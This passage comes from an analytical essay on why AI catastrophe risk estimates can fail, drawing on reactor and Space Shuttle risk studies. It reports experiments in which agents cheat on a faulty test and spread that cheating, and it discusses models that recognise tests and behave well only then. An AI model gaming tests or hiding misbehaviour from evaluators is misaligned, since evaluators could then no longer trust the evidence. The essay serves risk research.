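Links between steps can raise the risk considerably. Suppose an attack has nine steps, each with an average success rate of 74%. Multiplying the averages gives about a 7% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if every step succeeds 90% of the time at half of the companies and 58% of the time at the other half, the average chance of a complete attack is about 20%. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, but it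 is hard to know whether experts can make that adjustment in their heads. The model also leaves out the likelihood that more criminals would join in if attacks succeeded more often.

Safeguards made of several AI agents have the same weakness as copies of one program, and the agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this influence using programming problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model, each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds.

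Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If two agents each cheated 2% of the time independently, both would cheat about once in 2,500 tries. If the second cheats 44% of the time after seeing the first do so, both would cheat about once in 114 tries, or 22 times as often. An analyst who measured each agent separately and multiplied the rates would underestimate how often both cheat.

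Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped more, holding the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

The effect may not be general. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

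Reactor analysts had to estimate shared failures from a few hundred events collected over decades, while Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Dependence between agents may be worse than between pumps, but researchers can measure it much faster.

### Experts without outcomes

For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Some of the answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts also differed greatly in whether they gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average.

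Because such studies take weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% lower would reduce the total by a factor of 37, so moderate disagreements about inputs can produce huge disagreements about harm. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the AI's, in some cases more than ten times larger.

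The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and their estimates of total risk did not always rise with the AI's capability. Their closer agreement could reflect a better understanding of the question, but five versions of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues warn that the exercise becomes circular when the model making the estimate is similar to the model being assessed. A capable enough system might even give answers that serve its own aims.

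One early comparison with events concerns espionage by states. The simulated experts gave estimates implying that the best AI of 2025 would lower the expected harm, partly because they predicted that it would hinder skilled attackers. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. One campaign can't show that the total harm rose, but a skilled group evidently found the tools useful.

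Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked too. The 2022 tournament asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should, on this question alone, trust the specialists nearly four times as much. This only weakly supports the specialists' higher estimate of extinction risk, because predicting how well AI will do at mathematics is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

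Analysts can test an expert with calibration questions from the same field, as Cooke does, but only if the answers become known. The answer to whether an AI catastrophe will happen would come too late to be useful, but analysts can test experts' predictions about parts of the scenario. For example, researchers already run trials that measure how much an AI helps novices complete a hacking task, and they could ask experts to predict the results beforehand.

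### Developers assessing themselves

The companies that publish the most detailed assessments also sell the models they assess. This resembles the Shuttle programme, where NASA supplied the booster failure rate for its own risk study. However, there is no comparable document showing that an AI company ordered a lower number.

Some of the published evidence goes against the companies' interests. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It still rated the overall risk as very low, but added that such standards would be insufficient for more capable models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on a personal blog, describes an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse that the company had not noticed earlier. These are management failures, and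 a risk estimate that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong throughout the gap.

Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The increase suggests that the company wasn't simply choosing a reassuring label. But the labels have no stated frequency, so readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. For the same reason, no number of accidents could show that "low" was wrong, as they could for an estimate of core damage frequency.

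Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk assessments without overturning the conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned using staff surveys as evidence, because its own research had found that similar surveys tend to get poorly calibrated answers.

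AI companies are now giving reviewers closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company with access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. OpenAI's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

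These arrangements do more to stop a company from hiding an unwelcome result than to stop it from choosing what gets studied. TEPCO's risk studies would have missed tsunamis even if an honest outsider had checked them, as long as the outsider was asked to review only failures inside the plant. The workshop participants wanted evaluators who do not also sell services to the companies they audit. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith, since otherwise a company may prefer not to look for one.

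### Assessments that go out of date

A reactor PRA may describe its plant reasonably well for years, but an AI risk assessment can fail to cover a developer's newest model within months. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online commentary, notes that Anthropic's August report covered the situation on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. At that date, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally.

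The cyber models partly address this problem because they link test scores to harm, so an analyst can look up the estimate for a better AI without questioning the experts again. For an AI that solves every problem in both sets, the most likely harm from the ransomware scenario rises from $103 million to $196 million a year. But the scale ends at a perfect score, and an AI that gets one may be far more capable than the tests can show. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

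The risk can also change while the model stays the same. In Vaid's experiments, which kept the model and its instructions constant, 4% of agents broke the rules when their teammates' record contained honest work, but 94% did so after seeing cheating that had been accepted. A customer who puts an agent assessed alone into a team has created a new system, much as Alaska Airlines did when it lengthened its greasing intervals, and the developer may never learn of the change.

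Safety standards can also loosen over time. Many companies judge a new model by how much danger it adds to what existing models already make possible. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each release may add 50% to the risk of the one before, five releases can multiply the risk by 7.6 without anyone breaking a rule. NASA came to accept O-ring damage on the space shuttle in much the same way.

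The workshop participants broadly agreed that estimates should be updated when new evidence appears, such as a more capable model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. They also doubted that the field had enough people to keep up.

### Attackers that adapt and models that recognise tests

Ordinary PRA relies on engineers being able to measure how often each part of a system fails. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that modern AI can't be analysed this way, because nobody can divide a neural network into components, find their failure rates and combine them. AI may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

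Trees can still be useful, because the ransomware model divides the attack into parts without having to divide the AI. But a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop unless analysts extend it, so it has trouble representing a contest in which attackers change their methods because defenders have changed theirs.

Such contests were largely absent from the accidents in earlier sections. Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest defense. Suppose that attackers can break into a company by two routes, one that succeeds 6% of the time and another that succeeds 5% of the time, and have time to try only one. They will use the first. If the company closes that route completely, a model that includes no other route will show the risk falling to zero, but the attackers will switch to the second and still succeed 5% of the time. The past frequency of an attack is also a poor guide to its future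 frequency if AI suddenly makes the attack cheaper.

An AI that can recognise tests creates a different problem, because it weakens the evidence about every scenario. METR calls this ability evaluation awareness. Suppose that a dangerous model would misbehave in 10% of realistic tasks. If it can't tell tests from real use, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is about one in 38,000, so a perfect record would be almost conclusive evidence against that danger. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in them, it misbehaves in only 1% of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 is 37%, so a perfect record would be only weak evidence.

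Real use is harder to mistake for a test, and METR said its confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Such a record is weak direct evidence about catastrophes, since a month without one rules out only rates above about 36 a year, with 95% confidence. The record is useful mainly because smaller incidents might come before a catastrophe, but a model that misbehaved only when the stakes were high might not cause any.

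Unlike an AI model, a pump cannot detect its monthly test and mask a fault. Developers can make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has detected a possible test. Neither method yet has a known error rate that an analyst could use in a calculation.

### A ranking for AI

The ranking below applies to estimates of the total risk of an AI catastrophe. It is based on how large an error each cause could produce, whether the problem is worse for AI than it was for reactors or NASA, and whether analysts have a remedy that works.

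| Rank | Cause | What AI changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Omitted scenarios | Uses are open-ended, and the system can act by itself | Search for hazards and learn from incidents, with no way to check coverage |
| 2 | Inputs and judgments | Few outcomes exist, and models may recognise tests | Calibrate experts on parts of a scenario |
| 3 | Drift | New models and uses appear within months | Reassess after each change, if anyone reports it |
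| 4 | Shared failures | Copies share faults and influence each other | Measure the links in experiments |
| 5 | Form of the model | Attackers and defenders respond to each other | Use several kinds of model |
| 6 | Institutional pressure | Developers hold most of the evidence | Give outsiders access and let them publish |
| 7 | Operator actions | People have to supervise faster and more numerous actions | Test supervisors in realistic exercises |
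| 8 | Management | Companies change their procedures quickly | Inspect and audit |

Omitted scenarios are the greatest threat to estimates of AI risk because there is no limit to how much risk they can leave out. If an expert's estimate for one scenario is ten times too low, only that part of the total is ten times too low, but a missing scenario could add more risk than everything in the model. AI risk analysts also have no statistic to warn them of omissions, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could count the near misses that its reactor models had failed to capture.

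Judgments rank above drift because reassessing a new model does not help much if nobody can estimate the risk from its test scores. Shared failures rank fourth because experiments can reveal them before an accident. They would rank higher if only the size of the error mattered, since multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent can easily give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

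Operator actions rank much lower than they did among the older cases because the table counts harmful actions by AI agents as omitted scenarios. Counting the agents as operators would move operator actions close to the top.

### The case for a different order

The best order also depends on the type of estimate. Judgment should come first for an overall estimate, such as a 3% chance of extinction, because the person giving it has not added up a list of scenarios that might be incomplete. That person can also make some allowance for unknown dangers. Judgment also comes first for a narrow question, such as how much ransomware will cost small companies next year, because the scenario is familiar and past attacks are on record.

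There would be a strong case for ranking institutional pressure first if there were evidence that companies had suppressed scenarios that would delay a release. Developers decide which models to assess, which tests to run and how much outsiders see, so their incentives affect every other cause in the table. More imaginative analysts would not help if a company left out the scenarios they thought of. But the cases above contain honest admissions as well as late discoveries, which fit ordinary error about as well as pressure. The evidence could change once embedded assessors have published more.

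A third view is that the greatest threat comes from models that recognise tests. If a model can behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, even well-calibrated experts with a complete set of scenarios would base their estimates on false evidence. This worry grows as models become more capable. For now, it applies mainly to the risk that a model misbehaves on its own. It applies less to misuse, because criminals want a model to show its full abilities and their attacks leave evidence outside tests.

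### Why quantify at all?

Even Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue for quantifying risk mostly because it allows comparisons. In the ransomware example, the higher chance of a successful attack accounts for more than half of the increase in harm, measured on a logarithmic scale, and attackers improve most at running malicious code. A company could use this to decide which defence to strengthen first, even if every dollar figure were ten times too high. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest comparing several imperfect models, because they may all rank the same measure best even if their damage estimates differ. The teams that assessed the ammonia store similarly agreed on rankings but not on frequencies.

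Numbers also make it easier to find out who is wrong. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not realise that one means twice the damage and the other twenty times. Murray and colleagues add that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in cybercrime losses and yearly losses stay flat, its builders have strong evidence of a mistake. No such test exists for extinction, but accurate predictions of cybercrime losses would give some reason to trust the method on related risks.

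An unreliable total can justify stopping more easily than proceeding. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most $100 million a year to the harm from cybercrime. If a cautious estimate for the ransomware scenario alone exceeds that limit, the regulator can decide to stop without estimating the other scenarios. If the estimate is $10 million, the regulator still needs to estimate how much the missing scenarios would add.
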